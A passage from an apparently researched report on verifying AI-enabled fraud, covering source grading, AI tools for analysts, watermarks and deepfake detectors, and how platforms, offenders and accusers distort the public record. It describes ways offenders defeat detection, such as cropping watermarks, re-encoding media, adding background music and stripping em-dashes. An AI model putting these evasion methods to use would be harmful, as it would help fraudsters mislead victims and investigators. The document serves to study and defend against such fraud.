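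The council says in a statement on Wednesday morning that eleven residents rang its switchboard on Monday about demands for payment, and that seven of them said the caller had claimed to be Pryce. It adds that it never takes payments by phone. All eleven rang before Moira wrote her post, so none of them could have got the idea from her. The analyst grades the statement B1 and changes the grade of Moira's post to F1, because others have now confirmed her story but her general reliability is still unknown.

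| Report that callers posed as Pryce | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dan's post | F6 | Unknown source, nothing to compare |
| Moira's earlier post | F6 | Same story, still no basis for a judgement |
| Moira's post, after her reply | F3 | Named witness, specific details |
| Moira's post, after checks | F2 | Date, time and charge all fit |
| Newspaper article | B2 | Reliable source repeating Dan's post |
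| Council statement | B1 | Separate complaints that predate the posts |

The Protocol asks investigators to develop several working hypotheses and favour none of them. The analyst considers four:

- The council really did ring residents about garden waste. Its statement makes this very unlikely.
- Someone invented the story to embarrass Pryce. This would require most of the eleven complainants to take part or fall for it, and they rang before the story was public.
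- A person imitated Pryce, or simply gave her name over a bad line.
- The callers used a cloned voice.

The last two both fit the evidence. Moira's father recognised the voice, which slightly favours a clone, but a man who expects to hear someone he knows may be fooled by a weaker imitation. Nobody has published a recording. The analyst grades Dan's claim about AI as F3, even though the evidence for the calls is now graded B1.

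She told the council and the bank about the calls on Tuesday evening, when Moira's post was still graded F3. Her tip might have prompted the council's statement, so it matters that the residents' complaints predated the tip. On Wednesday she issues a public warning about the calls. The warning omits the displayed phone number, which could belong to an innocent person.

Finally, she logs what would change her mind. A recording could help settle whether the voice was a clone. If the council had hired a debt-collection company without telling its press office, the case for fraud would be much weaker.

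In writing up the result, the analyst uses the Ministry of Defence's fixed vocabulary for probability. "Almost certain" means about 95 per cent or more, "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 per cent, and "realistic possibility" means 40 to just under 50 per cent. These terms apply to a conclusion drawn from all the evidence, whereas a grade such as B1 applies to a single report. Her finding reads:

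> Callers posing as Councillor Pryce almost certainly asked Harnwick residents for money on Monday. There is a realistic possibility that they used a cloned voice, but we have found no recording. We do not know whether anyone paid.

The report passed the test in premise 3 because the fraudsters rang many people, some of whom complained to the council. If they had rung only Moira's father, her post would probably have stayed at F2. Many public accounts of cloned-voice calls will not get a better grade than that. A monitor can still record them, but it should list them separately from confirmed cases.

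### Speed and certainty

More Harnwick residents might have paid while the analyst waited for a second source. The UK Ministry of Defence allows analysts to pass on unprocessed information when time is short, if they warn recipients that it may be unreliable.

How sure the analyst needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the fraud is real, *B* the harm that a warning would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm that a false alarm would do. A warning is worth giving when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

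*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

A false tip given privately to a bank may do only a tenth as much harm as a correct one would prevent. The tip is then worth giving if the fraud is more than about 9 per cent likely. If publicly naming the person whose account received the money would do nine times as much harm when wrong as it would prevent when right, the analyst should be more than 90 per cent sure that the person was involved. Nobody can measure *B* and *C* precisely, but rough guesses are enough to show that a tip, a public warning and an accusation need different standards of proof.

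The same goes for documentation. PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) argues that a formal chain of custody is a reasonable demand on a war crimes investigator but not on a reporter with a deadline, and that pretending otherwise leads to "compliance theater". It still recommends that journalists archive their material carefully. This seems right for fraud too. A consumer group that wants to warn residents tonight can do without a formal custody log, but it needs the web address, a dated capture and preferably a hash, which take a few minutes to save and may be impossible to obtain tomorrow.

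### AI tools for analysts

If a case like Harnwick takes six hours to verify, then verifying all 90 posts that looked real in the hypothetical fraud search described earlier would take 540 hours, or more than three months of full-time work for one person. AI tools could save much of that time by translating posts, finding near-copies, extracting phone numbers and putting events in order. They might have found Moira's post within seconds.

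The main risk is that a tool invents a fact, which researchers call hallucination. Palmieri and colleagues found that more than 20 of the studies they reviewed raised this concern, but that only one OSINT system had a measured rate for the whole process. That rate was 4 per cent, under favourable conditions that other researchers could not reproduce. Even this rate could be too high for unsupervised use. If 4 per cent of statements were wrong, independently of one another, a report with 25 statements would have a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.96²⁵ ≈ 0.64).

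High test scores can also be misleading. In one comparison that Palmieri and colleagues describe, GPT-4o answered 91.25 per cent of multiple-choice cybersecurity questions correctly, while human experts averaged 72.24 per cent. In another test, based on a real threat analyst's working day, no model produced acceptable work on complex attackers. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones would very probably do better on both tests. But doing well on multiple-choice questions is still poor evidence that a tool can tell whether eleven complaints are independent.

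Palmieri and colleagues also found that researchers had tested AI agents for OSINT only in benign conditions. In a fraud investigation, however, the people under investigation can publish material designed to mislead the tool. Circular reporting is a danger even when nobody intends to mislead. A tool that summarises 15 articles about one study may correctly describe the study's findings as "widely reported", although the repetition adds no evidence.

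Palmieri and colleagues recommend using AI for collection and first sorting, and leaving verification and reporting to human analysts. That division may become too strict as the tools improve. A model can already do some verification, such as checking a council's video archive, if it returns the link and the exact time so that a person can confirm the result. The analyst should still decide which sources are independent and how to word the finding, because she will have to defend both decisions if Pryce or the bank objects.

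She also has to consider where the data goes. If she pastes Moira's posts into a commercial chatbot, she gives another company an elderly man's phone number and the details of an open investigation. She can remove the names and numbers first, or run an open-weight model on her own computer.

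## Showing that AI was used, and which system

The Harnwick analyst could show that someone had impersonated Councillor Pryce, but not that they had cloned her voice. Premise 4 requires a monitor to show that AI played a part. This can mean several things, some much harder to prove than others.

### Four claims

Suppose a video advertisement shows a finance minister recommending a fake trading platform. A monitor might claim that the video is synthetic, that AI was used in the fraud, that a particular company's system generated the video, or that someone generated it through a particular customer's account.

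| Claim | Public evidence that could support it | What normally settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The content is synthetic | The original footage, a watermark, the creator's admission, a detector result | Often public evidence; otherwise expert analysis of the earliest file |
| AI helped in the scheme | Synthetic content in a fraudulent advertisement, chatbot phrases in a message | The offender's devices or developer logs |
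| A named system was used | That system's watermark or signed record, leaked prompts or code | Developer logs |
| A named account used it | Very little, except a public request to a chatbot or a leaked access key | Developer logs and account details, usually through a court order |

An investigator can establish one of the first two claims without the other. Workers in the Date Bait scam used ChatGPT to write to victims, so AI helped in the scheme, but no outsider could have shown that a given flirtatious message was synthetic.

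A monitor that counts AI-enabled fraud needs only the second claim. The third matters to anyone who wants a developer to fix its product, and the fourth matters to a prosecutor. Even the fourth does not identify a person, because an account can be shared or stolen.

### Labels, signed records and watermarks

A visible label is the easiest evidence to use. Grok's images on X came from Grok's own account, so nobody had to work out which system made them. OpenAI's video generator, Sora, has put a visible mark on its videos, but anyone can crop it out.

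*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detection systems on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, and found that cropping can make such images harder to detect. GPT-5.6 rejected a post showing a train because it carried a Sora watermark, but accepted the cropped picture as plausible news footage. In 12 posts, cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and the text describing the supposed event. General-purpose AI models' detection rate on these posts fell by 45 percentage points after cropping.

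The names of AI systems in public discussion can also mislead. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) studied Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to misleading posts. Only about one in ten notes on AI-generated media named a system. Grok was named most often, but many of these mentions were links to an answer in which Grok had assessed the image. Anyone who counted names would therefore attribute images to Grok that it had only been asked to check.

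Content Credentials, a standard from the industry coalition C2PA, attach a signed record to a file. When a participating camera or AI tool saves a picture, it records how the picture was made, calculates a hash of the image and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and if the image is later changed, it will no longer match the hash. The record can be lost because it is stored alongside the image. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and platforms often strip such data when they compress an upload.

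Google's SynthID watermarks an image by changing its pixels in a pattern that is too faint to see but that Google's software can recognise. The watermark can survive a screenshot, which a signed record cannot. But Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, points out that people can weaken or remove watermarks, or use a generator that doesn't add them. Both watermarks and signed records also depend on developers choosing to adopt them (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026, *VendorBench-100*), so a fraudster with an open-weight model can leave them out.

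A watermark is therefore good evidence and can support both the first and third claims, but its absence shows almost nothing. A watermark also doesn't show that the scene is false, because someone who sharpens a real photograph with an AI tool may leave the same mark as someone who invents the whole scene. For example, Yu and colleagues include a post about an arrival at a hospital. The post disclosed AI enhancement, and fact-checkers also reported a watermark in the image.

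### What victims can tell by listening

Phone calls seldom leave a recording to examine, so the evidence is often what the victim heard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a figure of 80 per cent for voice clones mistaken for the real speaker. That figure comes from *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024), a study of a narrower question than this description suggests.

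The researchers cloned 220 people's voices with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. They played pairs of short clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said yes about 80 per cent of the time. They typically said yes to 11 per cent of pairs from two different people with similar voices. Nobody had told them that some of the voices were synthetic, so the 80 per cent figure measures how closely a clone resembles its target, not how often people miss a clone when they are listening for one.

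A second group of 300, who did listen for clones, correctly identified 61 per cent of the AI voices but also called 33 per cent of the real voices AI. They were therefore only about 1.8 times as likely to call a clone AI as to call a real voice AI (61 ÷ 33). If half of all suspicious recordings were clones, a listener's verdict of "AI" would raise the probability that a recording was a clone from 50 to 65 per cent.

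Suspicion of AI may be making listeners' verdicts on whether speech is fake less useful. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people. They identified 71 per cent of fakes, about the same as in earlier research, but their accuracy on genuine speech had fallen from 73 to 64 per cent. Fakes were therefore about 2.0 times as likely as genuine speech to be judged fake, down from about 2.7 times.

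A listener's belief that they recognised a voice, or that it sounded artificial, is therefore not good evidence of whether AI was used. This is a problem for any count that relies on victims to mention AI, as the FBI's does.

### Detectors outside the laboratory

Automated detectors look for traces that generators leave in pixels or sound. They can seem almost perfect on benchmark files, and vendors advertise their benchmark rankings. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a vendor's own paper, reports that the vendor's system placed first on a leaderboard of 28 systems.

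Detectors perform much worse on circulating media. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 1,975 images, 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine item, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average AUC of freely available models was 45 per cent lower for images, 48 per cent lower for audio and 50 per cent lower for video than in their original tests. The AUC of one audio detector, AASIST, fell from 1.00 to 0.43.

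The best commercial tools correctly classified about 82 per cent of images, 89 per cent of audio clips and 78 per cent of videos. The audio figure is probably too high, because when analysts could not trace a clip's origin, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

Better tuning can close some of the gap. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) adjusted one of the free image detectors and raised its accuracy from about 63 to 81 per cent. But detectors also face two problems that tuning may not solve.

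Resharing damages the evidence that AI was used. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) explains that detectors depend on signals that must survive compression, screen capture and calling software. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) simulated 20 rounds of social media re-encoding, which removed the faint trace that distinguishes generated video from real video and left compression marks common to both. Offenders can also hide the evidence unintentionally. Chandra and colleagues found that background music cut audio detectors' accuracy by 18 per cent, and people who make deepfakes often add music.

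The other problem is that generators keep changing. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) calls speech from a new kind of generator a fundamental problem for detectors. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six detectors on about 21,700 images from posts with Community Notes, half AI-generated and half genuine but misleadingly captioned. Overall accuracy ranged from 58 to 70 per cent. One detector, RINE, caught 75 per cent of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39 per cent of those from late 2025.

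Accuracy figures can hide how little a detector adds. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested commercial tools on 232 images and 173 videos from real political incidents. Accuracy ranged from 49 to 94 per cent on images and from 45 to 77 per cent on video. But most of the items were fake, so a program that called everything fake would have scored 86 per cent on images and about 82 per cent on video. Only four of the nine image tools and none of the three video tools beat those scores.

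A more useful measure, also applied to listeners above, is how much more often a detector flags AI content than genuine content. The table uses figures from Barrington et al., Yu et al., Chrysidis et al., and Deshmukh et al. The last column assumes that half the items a monitor checks are AI-made.

| Judge and test | AI items flagged | Genuine items flagged | Ratio | Chance that a flagged item is AI |
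|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human listeners (Barrington) | 61% | 33% | 1.9 | 65% |
| Average of ten specialised image detectors (Yu) | 28% | 12% | 2.4 | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini (Chrysidis) | 55% | 15% | 3.7 | 79% |
| Neural Defend's image detector (Deshmukh) | 99% | 14% | 6.9 | 87% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash (Yu) | 60% | 1.6% | 38 | 97% |

These tests used different material, so the table can't be used to rank the detectors. Neural Defend's result comes from only 100 deliberately difficult images, of which 21 were genuine. The differences are still large enough to matter. A flag from Gemini was strong evidence, while a flag from an average specialised detector was barely better evidence than a listener's judgement.

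A pass is much weaker evidence than a flag. Gemini missed 40 per cent of the AI images, so an image it passed would still have a 29 per cent chance of being AI-made. In the test by Deshmukh and colleagues, several tools raised no false alarms but caught only 25 to 35 per cent of the fakes. A monitor can reasonably use such a tool to support a finding that a picture is AI-made, but not to clear a suspicious one.

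Small edits are especially hard to catch. Yu and colleagues describe a photograph that someone submitted as proof of having cleared a fire hazard, but AI had removed two parked vehicles from it. None of the 24 tested systems both accepted the original and rejected the edited version.

Gemini's result may also be too optimistic for fraud and harassment. General-purpose models sometimes recognise a fake by using information about the event. One model rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because it had information that the sign had survived the wildfire. No model has such information about a schoolgirl whose classmate has faked a nude of her. Researchers have barely tested such cases. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, classified 438 papers on deepfake detection and found one that focused on intimate images made by the victim's peers and none on live calls. None of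 13 widely used benchmarks covered either. For recorded phone audio, *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) assembled a test set with 1,120 synthetic recordings, some fed directly into a call and others played through a loudspeaker. A monitor can only run this kind of detection on a call that somebody has recorded.

### Short messages

Scam messages are harder still, because they contain so little evidence. A text detector looks for small statistical differences between human and AI writing, and each word contributes a little. If words contributed independently, the separation between the two kinds of text would grow with the square root of the length:

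separation = *k* × √(number of words)

Here separation means the gap between the average scores of human and AI texts, measured in standard deviations, and *k* depends on the detector. Suppose a detector has a separation of 3 on 300-word texts. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of human texts, it will catch about 91 per cent of AI texts. On 12-word messages, such as "Hi Mum, my phone broke, this is my new number, text me", the separation falls to 0.6 and the detector catches only about 15 per cent. Real words aren't independent, but tests show the same pattern. In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025), every detector got worse as the researchers cut essays from about 300 words to 50.

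Some detectors do worse than chance on short texts. *Short-PHD* (2025) reports that DetectGPT, a well-known detector, had an AUC of 0.24 on short answers, which means it usually rated human answers as more likely to be AI-written than actual AI answers. The paper's own method, designed for short texts, did much better but still caught only 33 to 56 per cent of AI texts at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human ones.

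Scammers translate, edit and reuse scripts, so a message may be partly human and partly AI, which makes detection harder. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) cites evidence that false alarms fall disproportionately on people writing in a second language, as many workers in scam compounds do. Detectors' performance also depends on which model produced the text. One detector had an AUC of only 0.55 on text from Claude, compared with at least 0.88 for several other models. A monitor doesn't know which model a scammer used, so it can't know which figure applies.

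Leftover chatbot phrases are much better evidence. If a supposed lover writes "As an AI language model, I can't give financial advice", someone has probably pasted a chatbot's reply without reading it. The phrase is evidence that AI helped in the scheme, but it doesn't identify the system, because many chatbots use similar wording. Even if the reply names a chatbot, the name can be wrong, because models are trained on text generated by other companies' models. Searching for these phrases will find genuine cases, but only those involving careless offenders, so it can't show how many scammers use AI.

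### Offenders' statements and court records

Sometimes an offender or an associate publicly explains which AI system they used. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. Barrington and colleagues report that a magician, Paul Carpenter, made the audio with ElevenLabs for $150. Carpenter had described his work to journalists, so the public learned which system he used without access to the company's logs.

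But people who sell or commission such work, like the Yahoo Boys with their "AI tools packages", have reasons to exaggerate. A statement is more convincing if it includes something a monitor can check, such as the original file, a dated receipt or a demonstration that reproduces the voice.

Leaked records can show more. The AkiraBot archives contained OpenAI access keys, and each key belongs to a particular account. The keys were therefore evidence for every row in the table of claims except the first, though only OpenAI could link them to an account holder.

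Court records can contain similar evidence, because police can demand data from companies and seize devices. But a charging document sets out what the police believe before anyone has tested it. Two American school cases show why it matters that these claims are untested.

### The Pennsylvania cheerleading video

On 12 March 2021, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Bucks County woman created 'deepfake' videos to harass rivals* reported prosecutors' accusation that Raffaela Spone had anonymously sent cheerleading coaches fake photos and videos showing her daughter's rivals naked, drinking or smoking. The story made international news.

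At the time, the public had little evidence for the deepfake claim beyond the authorities' word. A police officer had said that a video of one girl vaping was a deepfake, and the girl said it was not real. A monitor following the College of Policing's advice would have asked how the officer knew.

About a month after the charges, Thalen reported in the Daily Dot that experts doubted anyone had used AI to make the video. According to Futurism, the deepfake researcher Henry Ajder thought it "very, very unlikely" that someone like Spone could have made it. Chris Umé, who created a famous series of Tom Cruise deepfakes, said the video was real.

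On 14 May, prosecutors backed away from their claim that Spone had used deepfakes. In Daily Dot's *Case against 'deepfake mom' falls apart after prosecutors backtrack*, the district attorney conceded that the original assessment "may not end up being accurate". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bucks County woman heading to trial for cyber harassment* (2021) reported that the harassment case would continue anyway. Gizmodo later reported that the images and videos were real. Spone received three years' probation for harassment and appealed.

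Investigators' powers helped them connect Spone to the anonymous messages, but did not show that the video was synthetic. Outside experts could challenge the claim that it was synthetic because they could watch the video themselves. If a database had recorded the case as AI-enabled harassment in March 2021, the entry would have been wrong about the use of AI, although the harassment did occur.

### The Pikesville recording

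In January 2024, a recording spread on social media in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, seemed to insult Black students, Jewish people and two teachers. Listeners could not check what he had said in private. A detector might have raised suspicions, but background noise added to the recording would have made the detector's result less reliable.

On 25 April, about 100 days after the clip appeared, the county's police chief announced "conclusive evidence" that it was not authentic (Michigan Public, 2024). Police charged the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien. They alleged that he had faked the recording after conversations with Eiswert about Darien's poor work performance (Fortune, 2024).

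The forensic evidence came from an expert under contract to the FBI. CBS News reported that he found that the file contained traces of AI-generated content and that a person had edited it afterwards, adding background noise to make it more realistic. In principle, an independent expert could have done this analysis in January with a good enough copy of the file.

An independent expert could not have traced the sender. According to a press report reproduced by FOP Lodge 4, a police union branch, detectives subpoenaed Google, AT&T and T-Mobile for records on the email account that had sent the recording. The records led to an internet address registered to Darien's grandmother, and the account's recovery phone number was registered to Darien. A school technician also found that he had accessed OpenAI tools and Microsoft's Bing Chat on the school network three times, most recently the day before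 the clip was released.

This was strong evidence that the recording was synthetic and that Darien was involved. He later entered an Alford plea to disrupting school operations, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt, so no trial tested the forensic analysis.

The evidence for a named system was much weaker. Good Morning America reported the detectives' allegation that Darien had used tools "such as OpenAI and Bing chat" to create the recording, and that he had a paid OpenAI account. But OpenAI did not offer the public a voice-cloning tool in January 2024. Darien could have used a chatbot to draft the script or find a cloning service, but visits to a chatbot's website don't show which program produced Eiswert's voice. Detectives would have needed the cloning service's records or the files on the computer that made the clip to establish that.

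## When offenders, platforms or accusers distort the public record

Premise 5 requires that nobody has distorted the record in a way the monitor misses. Someone who adds background noise to a fake recording, as in the Pikesville case, is tampering with the evidence.

Distortion here means a change to public traces that shifts what a monitor concludes. The change may be a deletion, an addition or an edit, and whoever makes it may not intend to mislead anyone. Distortion is worse than missing evidence because it can lead a careful monitor to a definite and wrong conclusion, such as that fraud has fallen by 95 per cent. By contrast, if nobody recorded a cloned-voice call, a monitor who knows about the gap can allow for it. Atherton does so when he describes the AI Incident Database's work as always covering "a fraction" of what happens.

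### Meta's ad library in Japan

In 2024, large numbers of fraudulent advertisements ran on Facebook and Instagram in Japan, including celebrity endorsements faked with AI. Meta feared that the government would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Reuters revealed the company's response on 31 December 2025 in an investigation based on internal company documents. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) reprints the investigation in full.

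The documents show that Meta knew Japanese officials were searching its ad library as a "simple test" of how well it dealt with scams. Employees identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find fraudulent advertisements. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted fraudulent-looking advertisements from both the library and Meta's platforms. They described this as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams and wanted problematic content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

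Within a few months, according to a memo, staff had found fewer than 100 such advertisements in the latest week and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator, Fumiaki Kobayashi, told a local news outlet that fraudulent advertisements were already decreasing. Japan did not impose the verification rules, but the documents can't show whether cleaner search results were the reason.

Meta added the method to a "general global playbook" that it used in other markets, including the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. Staff compiled a list of keywords that regulators in each country might search for. Meta also changed the library to show only active advertisements by default, which hid those it had already blocked. Each new search also made Meta's systems recheck the results for violations. A consumer group that runs the same search every Monday may therefore cause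 part of the fall it measures.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that this was not misleading, because the company was removing the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. He argued that fewer scam advertisements in the library meant fewer on the platforms, and said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50 per cent in a year. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the searches "regulatory theater".

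Stone and Abraham could both be right. Suppose 1,000 scam advertisements are running, 400 of them match the terms Meta is watching, and Meta deletes 380 of those.

| Scam advertisements | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the watched terms | 400 | 20 | 95% |
| All others | 600 | 600 | 0% |
| Total | 1,000 | 620 | 38% |

The 380 deletions are real enforcement and may well save people money, but a regulator who searches for the watched terms sees a fall of 95 per cent when the true fall is 38 per cent. The exaggeration grows as the watched terms cover a smaller share of the advertisements. If they covered only 100 of the 1,000, the same 95 per cent fall in search results would mean a true fall of 9.5 per cent. If fraudsters replaced every deleted advertisement with one that avoided the watched terms, the total would not fall at all.

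Reuters did not report how many scam advertisements ran in Japan before and after the searches, so nobody outside Meta can do this calculation with real figures. SiliconANGLE's *Reuters’ investigation claims Meta tried to deceive regulators over fake ads* (2026) says Reuters claimed that the deletions barely reduced the total, but the Reuters report does not go that far.

Enforcement can also move fraud between countries. When Taiwan required platforms to verify all advertisers, Meta found in its own experiments that its algorithms rerouted the fraudulent advertisements to users elsewhere. A monitor in Taipei would correctly find fewer scam advertisements there, but would be wrong to infer that fraudsters were advertising less.

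### Offenders who hide the signs

Fraudsters can show different content to reviewers and victims, as they do with "chameleon ads". They can also move from public channels to private ones. If a platform closes ten public Telegram-style channels and their members regroup in one that requires an invitation link, someone monitoring public channels will see a sharp drop in activity and may mistake it for a drop in fraud.

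Some offenders remove the signs that they used AI. By 2025, many people online saw frequent em-dashes (long dashes) as a sign of chatbot writing. In October that year, OpenAI reported that one scam network had asked ChatGPT to remove em-dashes from its text, or had apparently removed them by hand before publishing. The company concluded that the scammers knew about the online discussion of em-dashes.

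This would make any estimate that relied on em-dashes unreliable. If 60 per cent of AI-written scam messages contained one in January and only 20 per cent did in December, a monitor's count would fall by two-thirds even if fraudsters used AI just as much. The messages the monitor still flagged would increasingly come from careless scammers and from people who use em-dashes in their own writing.

Other published signs could lose their value in the same way. A cybersecurity professional whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed described a long contest in which defenders looked for activity timed too regularly to be human, attackers randomised their timing, and defenders then tried to recognise the randomising algorithms. A monitor that publishes its exact criteria lets other researchers check its work, but also tells fraudsters what to avoid.

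### Accusers and the Florida screenshot

In November 2024, police in Florida arrested a nurse, Melissa Sims, after an argument with her boyfriend, and a judge ordered her to have no contact with him. Police later arrested her again for breaking that order, over an insulting text message to him that appeared to come from her. Sims says he fabricated it with AI. *'No one verified the evidence'* (Pradelli and Mettendorf, 2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charge of breaking the order after eight months, and that Sims was acquitted of the original battery charge.

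The evidence that AI was involved is thin. LaGrone's *AI-generated fake evidence is landing people in jail* reports that the ex-boyfriend denies creating the message, and that Sims, the accused woman, complained that nobody could produce the original text or its metadata, only a screenshot. WFTV, an Orlando television station, reported that investigators later determined that the evidence may have been fabricated with AI, but its story quotes no investigator. Sims told the station that phone company records proved the messages were not real. Such records could show that her phone had not sent a message, but not whether someone had used AI or an ordinary image editor to make a picture of one.

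News reports disagree on how long Melissa Sims spent in jail, with WFTV giving 24 hours and Pradelli and Mettendorf two days. The AI Incident Database's page on her, *Melissa Sims*, lists one incident supported by one report. The entry's title is suitably cautious, describing her as "reportedly" jailed over a screenshot that was "allegedly" fabricated. Atherton groups the case with false legal citations and other failures in formal documents, so anyone counting only his harassment category would miss it.

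The public reports are not enough to establish whether Sims is right. If she is, a fabricated screenshot made an innocent woman look like a harasser. If she is wrong about the AI, the database contains a case of AI misuse that did not happen, or happened differently.

In a second Florida case, police charged a man with cyberstalking over threatening messages to his ex-girlfriend, and he suggested that she might have fabricated them with AI, according to Boca Post's *Boca Raton Man Arrested on Cyberstalking Charge*. The charge is unproven. In both cases, someone reading the news story learns that there are messages and that the accused person denies sending them, but has little else to distinguish a victim of fabrication from a harasser who falsely claims to be one.

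Investigators resolved a third case, in which a woman in St Petersburg, Florida, gave police a photograph of a man who she said had broken into her home and raped her. She later admitted that she had lied. Gadget Review's *AI Image Lands Woman in Jail for Fake Sex Assault Claim* reports that police found the AI-generated picture in a deleted folder dated several days before the alleged attack. Investigators using only public sources would not have had access to that folder.

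Detection software might not have helped in these cases either. For Pradelli and Mettendorf, Rob D'Ovidio, who teaches AI forensics at Drexel University, made a picture with AI and ran it through three well-known detectors. Their estimates of the probability that it was synthetic ranged from 1 to 62 per cent.

### Deniers and the liar's dividend

The legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined "liar's dividend" for the benefit deepfakes give to people caught on genuine recordings, who can now claim the recordings are fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the idea in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about a real scandal involving a politician or watched video of it. Some then saw an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as false or the video as a deepfake, while others saw no response.

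These denials raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations when they followed written reports. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. Against video, only one of four tests found a gain in support. That result is less reassuring for fraud than for political scandals, because the public evidence of a scam call is usually somebody's written account. The experiments took place in 2021 and 2022, when convincing fake video was much rarer, so denials of video may work better now.

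Even a general reminder that deepfakes exist can help a guilty person. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people an unaltered video of an actor playing an official who admits to taking a bribe. On a scale from −3 to 3, people who watched without a warning rated his guilt at 2.18 on average, compared with 1.49 for those who first read that deepfakes exist. The warned viewers were not significantly more likely to think that this video was fake. Each group had only 39 people, and both still tended to consider him guilty. Schiff and colleagues similarly found that denials raised support without consistently reducing belief in the scandal. A denial may therefore work by giving people a reason to withhold judgement, or an excuse to keep supporting someone they like.

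People who truthfully deny a fake may do less well. In another of Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, viewers knew from a specific warning that the confession was a deepfake, yet they rated the official's guilt at 0.87, compared with −0.40 among those who saw a version with the incriminating words obscured. The scenario was fictional, and some participants may have treated the video as part of the story they were supposed to judge. If the effect carries over to real life, a fabricated video can damage a victim's reputation even after she proves it is fake.

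Viewers also reject genuine footage even when nobody has denied it. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 36 silent clips, half of them AI-generated, to 87 people, who judged only 64 per cent of the real clips to be real. The viewers also accepted about 43 per cent of the AI clips as real, so they answered "AI" slightly less than half the time overall. These figures don't quite support the paper's conclusion that people have a general bias towards assuming videos are synthetic. But viewers did call real footage of natural scenery AI about half the time, so a monitor should give little weight to comments saying that a post "looks AI".

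Such comments may also have little to do with how the post looks. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) studied replies to a recording, posted on X in March 2024, that supposedly captured the Sudanese general al-Burhan talking with a deputy. The paper reports that investigators found the recording to be AI-generated and that commenters generally distrusted it, but only 10.3 per cent of the comments mentioned the use of AI. Most of the distrust arose because the post clashed with the commenters' politics, and a real recording with the same content would have met the same objection.

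A false denial can help an offender even if hardly anyone believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) makes this point about the International Criminal Court, where a commander confronted with a video of an unlawful order might say someone cloned his voice. The prosecution may then have to spend months proving the file is genuine. A small charity that accuses an advertiser of fraud might have to prove the same thing with far less money, which is another reason to keep the original file and a record of how it was collected.

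### Sellers on both sides

Criminals who sell AI tools can exaggerate fairly safely, because a dissatisfied buyer is unlikely to complain to the authorities. Other sellers, like the makers of 007TG, advertise an innocent purpose. Anyone who takes these sales pitches at face value could therefore overestimate the sellers who boast on Telegram and overlook those who hide what their tools are for.

Security companies sell protection against these tools, and alarming numbers help them sell it. Counts of forum posts are especially easy to misread. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Deepfake as a service' sees 39% spike in dark web conversations*, links such a rise to fears of more "fake boss" scams. The rise may reflect more fraud, but a count of conversations can also grow for other reasons. If forums contained 1,000 posts on the subject and one seller reposted his advertisement 390 times, the count would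 rise by 39 per cent without any new seller, customer or victim.

In their interview findings, Bollinger and colleagues discuss "commercial noise" and the need to be critical of sources. One interviewee said that models had achieved near-perfect scores on tests of hacking ability, yet AI-driven attacks were not overwhelming the teams that defend companies' networks. This is one person's impression, and defenders may not recognise AI-driven attacks. But it is a reason to question any report that treats a more capable tool, or more talk about one, as evidence of more crime.

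### What monitors can do about distortion

Monitors can counter Meta's keyword searches most directly by using search terms that the platform doesn't expect. In the example above, a monitor with a private list of terms might find a representative sample of 100 of the 1,000 scam advertisements. Forty of these would match the watched terms, and Meta would delete 38 of them. The monitor's count would fall from 100 to 62, matching the true fall of 38 per cent. If a public list of terms showed a fall of 95 per cent over the same period, the difference would suggest that somebody was cleaning up the public results.

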